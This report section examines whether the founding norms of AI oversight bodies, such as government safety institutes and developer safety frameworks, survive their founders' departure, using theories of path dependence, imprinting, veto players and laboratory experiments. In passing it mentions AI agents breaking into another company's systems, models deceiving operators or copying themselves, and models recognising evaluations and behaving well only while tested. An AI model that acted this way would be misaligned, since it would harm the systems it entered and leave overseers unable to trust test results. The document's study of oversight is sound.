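# Whether the founding norms of AI oversight bodies outlast their founders

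## What an AI oversight body is, and what it would mean for its norms to last

An AI oversight body is an organisation, or part of one, that tests advanced AI models, supervises the companies that build them, or checks decisions to release them. Governments run some of these bodies as institutes and offices, and AI developers run others as safety committees, boards and published sets of rules. Most are only a few years old, and their first leaders had little to copy. Britain's AI Security Institute recalled of its first year that "there was no playbook" for such an institute. Someone had to decide which models to test, who would see the results and who could block a release. The law settled few of these questions, and most of the answers rested on agreement and habit among a small number of people. This section of the report is about whether such norms last after those people leave, a question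 scholars asked about regulators, firms and laws long before anyone asked it about AI.

### Government institutes and offices

Until late 2023, governments mostly learned about a new model from its maker. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes the earlier norm as companies briefing officials on possible risks. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. That month, Britain turned a research taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024.

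*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together and finds that each is a government body built around technical experts, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes were also small and had little formal procedure, and none was in charge of AI policy as a whole. They do research, help to write standards and link governments with industry, and testing is central to all of this work.

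The institutes were more alike in design than in activity. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete tests, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development itself. A body that has barely begun testing has few working practices to lose, which matters when judging any later claim that its practices survived.

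The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank comparison, describes it as the only body in the group with regulatory powers. The European Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute.

The other institutes went without legal powers, which Araujo and colleagues think spared them paperwork and political fights. It also made them dependent on developers. An institute without legal powers gets access through a voluntary testing agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding in which a developer lets government staff examine its models. In May 2026 the American body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its 2024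 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer that leaves a voluntary agreement breaks no law, although Araujo and colleagues suspect that companies cooperate partly because they fear stricter rules if they refuse.

### What testing before release involves

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. The developer gives testers access to the model, and they set it tasks that resemble the feared misuse, try to break its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer and to government. NIST explains that developers frequently give the American testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack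 if it refuses to plan one.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding text, lists four early priorities for testing: abilities that help criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, how well safeguards withstand attack, and abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

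A recent British test shows the scale of the work. The institute spent five months building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulated computer network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in just over five hours without human help, the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute switched off the usual safeguards and called the result a lower bound on what the model can do. But the simulation had no human defenders, which made it easier to attack than most real networks. Interpreting such a result takes judgement, which is one reason it matters who does it.

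In Britain, a bad test result has no formal consequences. The founders wanted an early warning system, and the founding text rules out a pass or fail mark. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, told its members that developers would still make release decisions.

### How developers oversee themselves

Inside a company, by contrast, a test result can be tied to a decision through a frontier safety framework, a document in which the developer publicly states which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The framework is built around capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. One threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. If tests show that a model has reached it, the company must have certain protections in place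 before releasing the model or, in stricter versions, before training it further.

CFG recounts that governments and companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds of this kind. Where to set them was then an open technical problem, and in practice each developer set its own.

Oversight involves people as well as the document. A safety committee may review the test results and advise, an executive or the board may make the decision, and outside evaluators may check the work. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations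 with the engineers.

This arrangement is weak because a single company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The company can also rewrite the threshold, so a successor who finds the framework inconvenient can change it instead of breaking it.

### The founding norms

A founding norm is a rule or practice for evaluation, release or oversight, written or unwritten, that a body adopts early on, under its first leaders. Five such norms appear in both kinds of body.

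1. Test before release. Somebody examines a new model for dangerous capabilities while it is still possible to hold it back.
2. Give outsiders access. People whom the developer does not employ get to examine the model. British ministers justified this by noting that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. Their own text was cautious, though: the government would "seek" access for the institute.
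3. Publish results. This norm had limits from the start. The UK government promised to share findings "appropriately", and techUK reported that the institute would keep its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and release only selected results.
4. Keep testing apart from regulation. "The Institute is not a regulator" is the British wording. The European Union never adopted this norm.
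5. Stop when safeguards are not ready. This one belongs to the developers. The British institute's founders expressly declined responsibility for release decisions.

The five norms are not equally easy to keep, so they probably won't all last equally long. An institute can decide on its own to keep publishing, but it can keep testing unreleased models only if developers keep sending them. A norm that requires a company to stop costs it revenue, possibly a great deal, whenever the norm applies.

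### Founders and their exit

A founder is a person who set a body's first norms: its first director, chair or senior staff, the minister or legislator who designed it, or, at a company, the founding executives and the people who wrote its safety documents. The British institute had several founders. Michelle Donelan, as Secretary of State, presented the plan to Parliament. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, backed it strongly, and Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair.

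Founder exit occurs when a founder loses the position from which they could set or defend the norm. Resignation, dismissal, a lost election and the end of a term all count, as does a move to an advisory post without authority, even if the body still lists the founder on its website. When a body has several founders, they rarely leave on the same day, so it makes more sense to identify a first and a last exit than a single date.

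### Three tests of survival

A norm can survive in three senses. Its wording persists if the text still stands, its practice persists if people still act on the norm, and its purpose persists if the norm still serves its original aim.

An institute's charter might read, "We evaluate every major model before release." The first director takes this to mean four weeks of work by a full team, and she telephones chief executives when a model arrives late. After she leaves, her successor, who dislikes quarrels, lets developers start sending their models two days before launch. The staff run an automated set of questions overnight and file the scores. The charter is unchanged and still accurate, but the institute no longer does the four-week evaluations that its first director established.

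An oversight body's name can also change while its duties continue. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The American testing body changed its name to match. Its duties still include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks to national security, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so the new wording is poor evidence that its practice has changed.

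Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge because founders often want several things at once. The British founders did state a main aim, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and they allowed the institute to adjust its activities within that aim. An institute can therefore change its practices and still be faithful to its founders' purpose. If it kept running its 2023 tests on the models of 2026, it would preserve its practice perfectly but fail that purpose, because it would learn almost nothing.

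Changes in a body's written norms are also easier to check than changes in its practice, because anyone can compare two versions of a text, while practice is visible only if somebody publishes a record of it. In May 2026, NIST reported that more than 40 American evaluations had been completed, some on unreleased models, but outsiders can check little of that. Vague wording also survives easily, since a promise to share findings "appropriately" is compatible with almost any amount of sharing.

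### Why a change after the founders leave proves little by itself

Suppose a director leaves in January and her institute has stopped publishing by December. Other events that year may have caused it to stop, so the timing alone doesn't show that publication depended on her.

The government may have changed around the time the founder left. When the founder is a minister, a lost election causes both changes. Sunak's defeat in July 2024 removed the British institute's political patron and replaced the governing party on the same day, so careful dating cannot separate their effects. A chair or a head of research can stay on through an election, so their departures are more informative. In the American case, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a body changing its identity and purpose while a new administration and Congress worked out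 what they wanted from AI.

A norm may change because the technology has changed. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. The original founders would also have had to revise a norm of testing just before release, because such a test comes too late to prevent harm that occurs in training.

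Competition may have grown. A developer that waits four weeks for testers loses little if its rivals are a year behind, but perhaps a great deal if they are a month behind. An executive can sincerely hold the same view of testing in both situations and still act differently.

Sometimes a decision in another country, rather than anyone's departure, changes what an oversight body can do. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, take the episode as a sign that the institute can no longer count on privileged access.

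Several possible causes can also occur together. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, described an American centre that had stopped publishing its research. The centre had no permanent director, having lost one within days of hiring him and the next after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Any of these facts could explain why the centre stopped publishing. Causation can also run the other way, as when a founder resigns because a norm is weakening.

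Norms also change at bodies whose founders are still in charge, so comparing them with bodies whose founders have left would help. OpenAI widened outsiders' access to its models in autumn 2026 while Sam Altman, one of its founders, was still chief executive. ITPro reports that it did so under political pressure after that summer's incidents. That change increased oversight, but others reduce it. If companies still run by their founders loosen their rules about as often as companies whose founders have left, while facing the same rivals and governments, then the departures explain little. The comparison is rough because there are few such bodies, and founders who stay probably differ from those who leave.

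A norm's survival also needs scrutiny, because a norm can persist whether or not the people at the body still support it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, as its founders had intended. But it has no power to compel a company to share a model, and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, giving it that power would take legislation. The separation of testing from regulation therefore lasts as long as Parliament does nothing, regardless of what the institute's staff now think of it.

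## Theories of why early rules bind successors, and of how they are lost

Parliament's inaction keeps the British institute from regulating, whatever its staff now think. Successors may also keep an old rule because replacing it would take too much money or effort, because their predecessors taught it to them, because they have come to care about it, or because the founders took steps to stop them changing it. Social scientists have a theory for each of these reasons, developed mostly to explain firms, technologies and American federal agencies. The theories differ on how much a founder's departure should matter.

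### Path dependence

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. People drive on either side at first, but each side gets safer as more drivers choose it, so once one side is far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning may decide which side wins, so nobody could predict the winner, and it needn't be the better side. Once everyone drives on the same side, small inducements to individual drivers would not get them to switch.

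Path dependence is a process in which early steps in one direction make further steps in that direction more likely and reversal harder. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any case in which earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers the narrow sense because the loose one may mean little more than "history matters". David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, likewise complains that the meaning of "history matters" was still unclear a decade after the phrase became fashionable among economists.

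Arthur turned the island example into a model with two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter. One type initially prefers A and the other prefers B. Adopters arrive in random order and each makes one permanent choice. Each adoption of a technology raises its payoff for later adopters.

Suppose that a person of the first type values A at 10 and B at 8, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds half a point to its value. If B gets five adopters ahead, its 2.5-point gain outweighs her 2-point preference for A, so she picks B too, as does everyone after her. If the other type values A at 8 and B at 10, A wins once it is five ahead. Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, and it takes 25 arrivals on average for either technology to get five ahead. If adoption instead lowers a technology's payoff, as when demand for it raises the price of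 its inputs, neither gets far ahead and the two share the market.

Arthur called the growing payoffs "increasing returns", and Pierson takes from Arthur's later work four conditions that produce them. All four have counterparts in an AI testing body.

High set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have already paid for. For example, testing one more model on the British institute's Zero Energy network costs far less than building a different kind of test.

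A practice becomes easier and more effective as people gain experience with it. Testers who have spent two years getting around safeguards become good at it, and much of that skill would be useless to a body that only reviewed paperwork.

Coordination matters when an activity is more beneficial the more others do it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the railways it connects with use it. If several governments accept the same arrangements for access to a model, a developer can prepare once for all of them, and no government gains much by changing its arrangements alone.

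Adaptive expectations arise because people try to back the option that others will back. A developer that expects testing to continue will hire staff to deal with the testers, while one that expects it to lapse after the next election won't, which makes the lapse more likely. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about others' future choices can make lock-in worse.

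Expectations are also the main reason to think that a norm could outlast its founder. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) argues that shared experience gives people consistent expectations of one another, which lets them coordinate without central direction. If every developer expects the others to submit their models, submissions can continue after the director who first telephoned them retires.

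### The urn and the copied norm

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In an oversight body, a red ball might stand for a time staff tested a model properly, and a blue ball for a time they approved one without proper testing. Each decision would make the same decision more likely next time.

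With *r* red balls among *N*, the next draw is red with probability *r*/*N*. The red share then becomes (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) if the draw is red, or *r*/(*N* + 1) if it is blue. Weighting these two results by their probabilities gives *r*/*N*, the share before the draw. The expected red share after any number of further draws, and in the long run, therefore equals the current share.

The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, so the expected long-run share of red is 1/2. After one red draw, it holds two reds and one blue, and the expected share rises to 2/3. If the first three draws are all red, it holds four reds and one blue, the expected share is 4/5, and the chance that red ends up in the majority is 15 in 16.

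The same run of reds has little effect later. In an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, three reds in a row raise the expected share of red only from 50% to about 51.5%. This is a mathematical reason to care about an oversight body's first few decisions. The model also implies that those decisions keep their effect after a founder leaves, because the departure removes no balls from the urn.

But the urn does not drive red's share towards 100%. At an expected share of 4/5, the staff still wave through one AI model in five. Pierson notes that this urn is a special case and that much of social life is probably closer to models with only two possible outcomes. Arthur's model is one of these, since one technology eventually takes every new adopter. The urn model also leaves out anyone who could empty the urn and start again, as a minister or chief executive sometimes can.

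A norm that people merely copy behaves quite differently. Suppose that each cohort of staff learns a practice from the one before and that 90% of it gets through. After *n* cohorts 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> of the practice is left, which is half after about 6.6 cohorts and 12% after 20. If a cohort lasts two years, the practice halves in about 13 years. Fidelity makes an enormous difference: at 99%, halving takes 69 cohorts. (Lynne Zucker's 1977 experiment was about what makes fidelity high or low.)

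A copied norm does not become more secure with age. After surviving ten cohorts, it still loses a tenth of what remains in the eleventh, whereas in the urn model every past draw makes the present share harder to shift. A testing norm resembles the urn if using it changes something outside people's heads, such as equipment, contracts or other organisations' plans. Otherwise it resembles the copied norm.

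### How far the argument carries from markets to oversight

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that harmful lock-in should be rare where anyone could have avoided it. If one option is worse now but better in the long run, investors can profit by backing it early. Patents and capital markets exist partly to let them do so.

Pierson replies that politics lacks most of these correctives. A bad agency does not usually lose its customers to rivals. Results are hard to measure, and people filter new information to fit what they already believe. People in authority can also rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage in power can grow. And political rules are often designed to be hard to change.

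Pierson's argument is persuasive for government institutes but much less so for companies. He observes that a firm's owners can generally remake it as they choose, and AI developers also have aggressive competitors. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a developer's safety document to become hard to change, unless customers, insurers or governments have come to rely on it.

Pierson also argues that short time horizons favour existing arrangements, because whoever changes course bears the losses now and somebody else gets the benefits later. They have the opposite effect on a norm of stopping when safeguards are not ready. Keeping the norm costs the company revenue this quarter, while the accident it prevents might have happened years later or not at all, so an impatient successor has a reason to drop it.

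Pierson's evidence for political persistence includes Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. That record is impressive, but the count includes only groups that had already grown large, and a group can keep its members while replacing all its founders' rules.

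Governments can also sometimes move everyone to a new path at once. Pierson cites Britain's adoption of metric units, though he considers it a modest case because switching took few resources and the difficulty was getting people to do it together. The White House's request to withhold new models from the British institute worked in a similar way. Sharing models had depended on what several companies expected of one another, and it stopped when a more powerful government changed those expectations.

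Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied Pierson's reasoning to AI governance before any of the present institutes existed. She warned that new institutions are hard to change once established, and that their make-up would limit or speed up whatever governments tried later. This especially concerned her because experts disagreed about how AI would develop, so founders would be fixing structures without knowing what those structures would have to handle. She also pointed out that governments facing a sudden change often fall back on existing bodies and legal texts, because that is quicker than creating new ones. A crisis might therefore entrench a testing institute's habits.

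Stix drew on research about other institutions, since AI bodies had no record yet. She also writes that building a new institution may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, which counts against lock-in. Successors can get around a founding norm by leaving the old body and its charter alone and giving the important work to a new one.

Early rules may also create feedback that weakens them. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists path dependence and lock-in alongside mobilisation and counter-mobilisation among the social mechanisms likely to shape AI's course. It criticises recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes things worse. The criticism also applies to oversight norms, because a rule that delays releases creates work for testers, who will defend it, but also gives developers a reason to organise against it. The definition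 of path dependence doesn't specify which group grows faster.

### Imprinting, and practices that people come to value

A founding norm can persist without becoming more useful every year. Imprinting is the effect that founding conditions still have on an organisation after those conditions have changed. Stinchcombe (1965) observed in *Social Structure and Organizations* that industries kept features of the period in which they arose. For example, industries that predated the factory relied more on family labour than later ones, which employed more clerks and trained professionals.

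Stinchcombe offered several reasons why an organisation might keep its old form. The form might still be the most efficient. Tradition, vested interests and a justifying ideology might preserve it. Or the organisation might face so little competition that it had no need to be better than the alternatives. Efficiency fits poorly with the other reasons, because if a form survives by being the best available, its history isn't needed to explain why it survives.

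Marquis and Tilcsik (2013), in *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*, defined imprinting more strictly. In their definition, during a short sensitive period when an organisation is unusually open to influence, it takes on features that reflect its surroundings, and these features persist after the surroundings have changed considerably. They also allow for more than one sensitive period. A merger, crisis or refounding can open an organisation to a new imprint, so the mark of the first leaders need not be permanent.

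The first three AI safety institutes may be examples of imprinting, since their governments announced them within about four months of one another and gave them much the same design. But the designs would also be similar if ministers had copied one another. It would be stronger evidence of imprinting if the institutes kept their shared features after the politics of 2023 had gone.

Imprinting does not explain why an organisation's members would keep its early practices. Philip Selznick's *Leadership in Administration* (1957) argues that an organisation begins as a tool for some task, and that its members gradually come to value its ways of working for their own sake and to see them as part of who they are. A tester who at first runs a four-week evaluation because it finds dangerous behaviour may later feel that a shorter one isn't real testing, and may resign if the organisation adopts one.

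Such attachment can protect a norm long after the person who introduced it has gone, particularly if the staff recruit people like themselves. But it protects the practice, not necessarily the aim. The same tester may defend the four-week evaluation even after models have learned to recognise it and behave well while it runs. Selznick thought that creating this kind of commitment was a large part of a leader's work, which suggests that a founder who only writes rules leaves much of that work undone.

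### Founders who design against their successors

Some founders rely on structural choice rather than habit or loyalty. They design an agency's procedures, funding and appointments so that later officials keep to the founders' aims. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast developed this theory in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), starting from the problem that legislators delegate work to officials who know more than they do and may want something different.

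Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency's staff move away from what its creators wanted. *A Race for the Regs* describes how an agency can use the authority lawmakers give it to make policies they do not want, leaving constituents less satisfied than the lawmakers intended. Punishing the agency afterwards is slow, and by then people may have adjusted to its decision.

If an agency has to announce a proposal, take comments and give reasons before acting, people who care about the original bargain learn of a departure in time to object. Procedures can also favour particular groups, through the burden of proof or the right to take part, so that the agency keeps hearing from those its creators meant to help. Scholars call this "stacking the deck". The founders of an AI institute could stack the deck by requiring a published reason whenever staff shorten a test, and by giving outside researchers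 the right to challenge that reason.

McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) treat such arrangements as an advance agreement among legislators and the president. Each would later be tempted to push the agency away from the deal, and the structure limits what each can do. In *The Political Economy of Law*, written under the joint pen name McNollgast, they extend the claim to later politicians, arguing that elected officials design procedures to shape the decisions of agencies, courts and future elected officials.

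There is some evidence that politicians behave like this. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* compares the design of American agencies with the political conditions in which legislators created them, including electoral turnover and conflict between Congress and the president. These conditions significantly affected the agencies' structure, process and monitoring, which is consistent with the idea that a coalition that fears interference makes it harder. However, this is evidence about what founders intended, and an agency built to resist successors may still give way to them.

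*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, pays doctors. The responsible agency took public comments on its plans. If the procedure had favoured the reform's intended beneficiaries, as the theory predicts, the agency should have responded most to the doctors who were supposed to gain. Instead, it responded more to those who expected lower fees. The article concludes that Congress may still have had plenty of influence, but that some procedures do not serve as instruments of political control.

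Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, was more pessimistic about how founders' precautions affect the agency. Politicians and interest groups know that their opponents may soon run the government, so they try to protect an agency by loading it with detailed rules and limiting everyone's discretion, including their own. As Pierson quotes him, they create "structures that even they cannot control". The opponents also help shape the original law and use that influence to weaken the agency from the start. The rules may then last for decades while the agency does its job badly.

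Opponents do not always want a weak agency, though. Foster and Warren argue in *From classical to progressive liberalism* that when power is shifting between social groups, the resulting strategic dilemma can produce broad political support for bureaucratic agencies. An agency with supporters on several sides should be less vulnerable to the next election than one that a single party forced through.

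Horn and Shepsle replied to McCubbins and his co-authors in 1989 that their remedy for disloyal staff had a drawback. Procedures that keep an agency obedient to the legislature that founded it also keep it obedient to later legislatures. Founders who guard tightly against disloyal staff therefore make coalition drift easier, in which later politicians with different aims redirect the agency and undo the founding bargain.

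The trade-off can be shown on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no testing and 10 means the strictest testing imaginable. Suppose the founding politicians want 5, the agency's staff want 7, and the politicians who may win the next election want 2. Under close control, the agency delivers 5 while the founders hold office and 2 if they lose it. If the founders insulate the agency, it delivers 7 throughout, which is always 2 points from what they want. Close control gives them exactly what they want if they win and leaves them 3 points away if they lose, so insulation is better for them only if they think their chance of losing is above two in three.

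Whether the public should want insulated agencies is a separate question. Shepsle (1999) called it "wrong-headed" to treat politics as the problem and design schemes that shield economic policy from it. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a moderate degree of insulation can bring policy closer to what most people want. Elected politicians respond to the majority but almost always end up on one side or the other of its position, and an agency that copied each of them exactly would do the same.

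### Who has to agree to a change

Structural choice works partly by adding veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a rule. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of policy stability on this idea. Assume that each veto player has a preferred point on the 0–10 line and accepts any proposal closer to it than the existing rule.

If the rule is at 5 and the two veto players want it at 4 and 7, the first accepts only points from 3 to 5 and the second only points from 5 to 9. No other point is acceptable to both, so the rule stays at 5, although neither player likes it best.

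Suppose a rule is set at 5, and two officials who must agree on any change want 7 and 8. Both prefer anything between 5 and 9 to the existing rule, so they can change it, and they will probably settle somewhere from 7 to 8. If one official controls the rule alone and wants 9, she can move it to 9 without anyone else's agreement.

Suppose the person who wants 4 is the founder. If her successor wants 8, the rule at 5 is vulnerable, because everybody with a veto now wants it higher. If her successor wants 1, the rule stays at 5. He dislikes it far more than she did, but his colleague at 7 blocks any move downwards. A rule can therefore last indefinitely even if two people with vetoes both dislike it, provided one wants it higher and the other wants it lower.

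A founder's departure matters most where the founder held a veto and the replacement favors changes the founder would have blocked, and less where many others hold vetoes. Many founding norms in AI oversight had few veto players from the start, because they rested on a minister's announcement, a director's habits or a company document that the company could revise.

Vetoes also protect departures from a rule. In the earlier example, with veto players at 4 and 7, if the staff begin to apply the rule as if it were set at 6, the player at 4 would like to correct them, but the player at 7 prefers the change and refuses. The staff therefore keep applying 6 even though the written rule is still 5. This gives founders a reason to control the staff in advance, since later politicians may be unable to agree on a correction.

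### Four ways to lose a norm

Repeal is the most visible way for a norm to end, but *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) and *Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describe slower ways that an institution can be transformed without a dramatic break. A rule requiring four weeks of testing before release could be lost in any of the four ways the later book concentrates on.

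In displacement, people replace the rule with another. A new minister might abolish the four-week test and let developers certify their own models.

Layering means adding new rules beside the old one. The minister keeps the four-week test but creates a two-day procedure for minor updates. Developers then describe more and more of their releases as minor updates, until the original rule covers hardly anything.

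Policy drift occurs when people leave a rule unchanged while circumstances change. For example, an institute might test only models above a certain size. If smaller models become just as dangerous and nobody revises the threshold, the institute will test a shrinking share of the dangerous models.

Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Officials continue the four-week test but use it to promote domestic companies' models to foreign buyers, and the report no longer includes findings that would embarrass the companies.

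| Route | Wording | Practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New text takes its place | People follow the new text | Depends on the replacement |
| Layering | Stands, with additions | Moves towards the added rules | Weakens as the additions cover more cases |
| Policy drift | Stands | Continues | Fails as circumstances change |
| Conversion | Stands | Changes direction | Gives way to another aim |

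Mahoney and Thelen link the route by which a rule changes to how easily its defenders can block a change and how much leeway people have in applying the rule. When there is little leeway, reformers can displace the rule if its defenders are weak, but tend to turn to layering if the defenders are strong. When there is a lot of leeway, officials can convert the rule if its defenders are weak, or neglect it and let it drift if the defenders are strong enough to prevent open change.

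Founders who add veto players to protect a rule from repeal therefore risk making it hard to correct, which is serious in a field where the systems being tested change every few months. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) use a formal model in which fixed laws have changing effects to show that legislative supermajorities and agency autonomy, which critics usually attack separately, can together limit the damage. For an AI body, this suggests putting the duty to test in a law that is hard to repeal and letting staff set and revise the tests.

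That division relies on the staff to use their freedom well. Unwritten practice can drift even when the law is stable. *Constitutional Drift and Political Dysfunction* argues, using the example of government fiscal crises, that bargaining among political elites often pulls informal decision-making norms away from their constitutional origins.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the body that oversees it to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* treated regulation as something that industries acquire and that works mainly for their benefit. His view has much in common with that of the Public Choice school, which, as McNollgast describe it, regards policy as something that politicians sell to the highest bidder.

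Companies can capture officials without bribing them, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later or spend most of their time with company staff. Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American development agency, found that the agency won over local farming interests by giving them a part in its work, and that those interests then changed its policies. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access is similarly exposed, since a tester who publishes a harsh report may wonder whether the company will share its next model.

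Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. They begin with zeal and public attention, lose both as the campaign that created them fades, and end up close to the industry they regulate. On his account, the first leaders' departure may coincide with the decline without causing it, since the public would have lost interest anyway.

### What each theory would lead one to expect

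The obvious complaint about path dependence is that people invoke it after the fact. They can say that a testing rule survived because its early years locked it in, or that it collapsed because the process had not gone far enough or some shock disrupted it. Arthur's model seems to encourage this, since one of its main results is that nobody can predict the winner.

The complaint is fair against anyone who offers "path dependence" as the whole explanation. But even when the early choice is unpredictable, some of what follows can be predicted. Arthur could predict that switching sides of the road would get harder as the number of drivers grew, without knowing which side the islanders would choose. Pierson asks researchers to identify the mechanism that keeps reproducing the early choice. The candidate mechanisms lead to different predictions about when a norm should weaken and how the founders'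 exit should affect it.

- Increasing returns: the norm becomes safer with use, as equipment, skills and other organisations' plans accumulate around it. Early interruptions do more harm than late ones. A founder's exit matters in the first year or two and much less after that.
- Simple copying: the norm loses a roughly constant share with each cohort, however old it is. Its decline follows staff turnover, and the exit of one famous founder makes no special difference.
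- Imprinting: bodies founded in the same period keep their common features after conditions change, and bodies founded later look different. Change clusters around refoundings, mergers and crises.
- Practices valued for themselves: staff defend the norm even when it is costly or no longer works, and some protest or resign when leaders drop it. The practice can outlive its purpose.
- Structural choice: norms with legal protection outlast similar norms without it, including under hostile governments. Removing the protection endangers the norm even if its founders are still in place.
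- Bureaucratic drift: practice moves when the staff or their views change, while the politicians in charge remain the same.
- Coalition drift: norms change after elections or other transfers of control, including at bodies whose original director stays on. Closely controlled agencies change fastest.
- Veto players: a rule changes when everyone who can block a change comes to want it moved in the same direction. A founder without a veto can leave without affecting the text.
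- Policy drift: the text and the routine continue while the rule catches a falling share of the dangerous cases. Founders who stay but do not update the rule get the same result.
- Capture: changes mostly favour the industry, and the norms that cost companies most go first. The body becomes gentler as its dependence on companies grows, whoever leads it.

Some of these predictions overlap. Structural choice and increasing returns both predict that a legal duty to test should survive if developers have built whole departments around it, so its survival would not show which mechanism was responsible. Repealing the duty would help to distinguish them. If developers kept submitting models afterward, their investments would be a better explanation than the law.

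## Laboratory experiments on norms whose originators have left

In the laboratory, experimenters can study founders' departures without the changes of government or competition that often accompany them in real institutes. They give a small group a norm, replace its members one at a time, and keep recording the group's behavior after everyone who introduced the norm has left. If the norm then weakens, turnover is the most likely cause.

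### A planted norm about a light that does not move

Many of these experiments use the autokinetic illusion, in which a fixed point of light seems to move when viewed in a completely dark room. Muzafer Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937) explains that this happens because there are no other visible points by which to locate the light. When experimenters ask how far it moved, people answer sincerely, although the true distance is zero. Groups can therefore settle on quite different standards, with nothing in the room to prove them wrong.

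In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the autokinetic illusion, in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. They placed confederates, who worked for them and posed as participants, in small groups and had them call out estimates of 15 or 16 inches for the movement. People judging without confederates averaged about 4 inches. After each round of judgments, or "generation", one member left and a newcomer joined. The confederates left first, so later newcomers learned the norm from people who did not know it had been planted.

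The experiment had six conditions. Two had no confederates, and people judged either alone or in groups of three. The other four had groups of two to four people, including one to three confederates at the start. The pressure was heaviest in the group that began with three confederates and one ordinary participant, which had no confederates left by its fourth generation.

In all four conditions with confederates, the estimates fell sharply towards the 4-inch level. Baum, Richerson and colleagues note in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (2004) that the exaggeration still outlasted the last confederate by several generations. The number of confederates made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest condition might produce a norm that never weakened.

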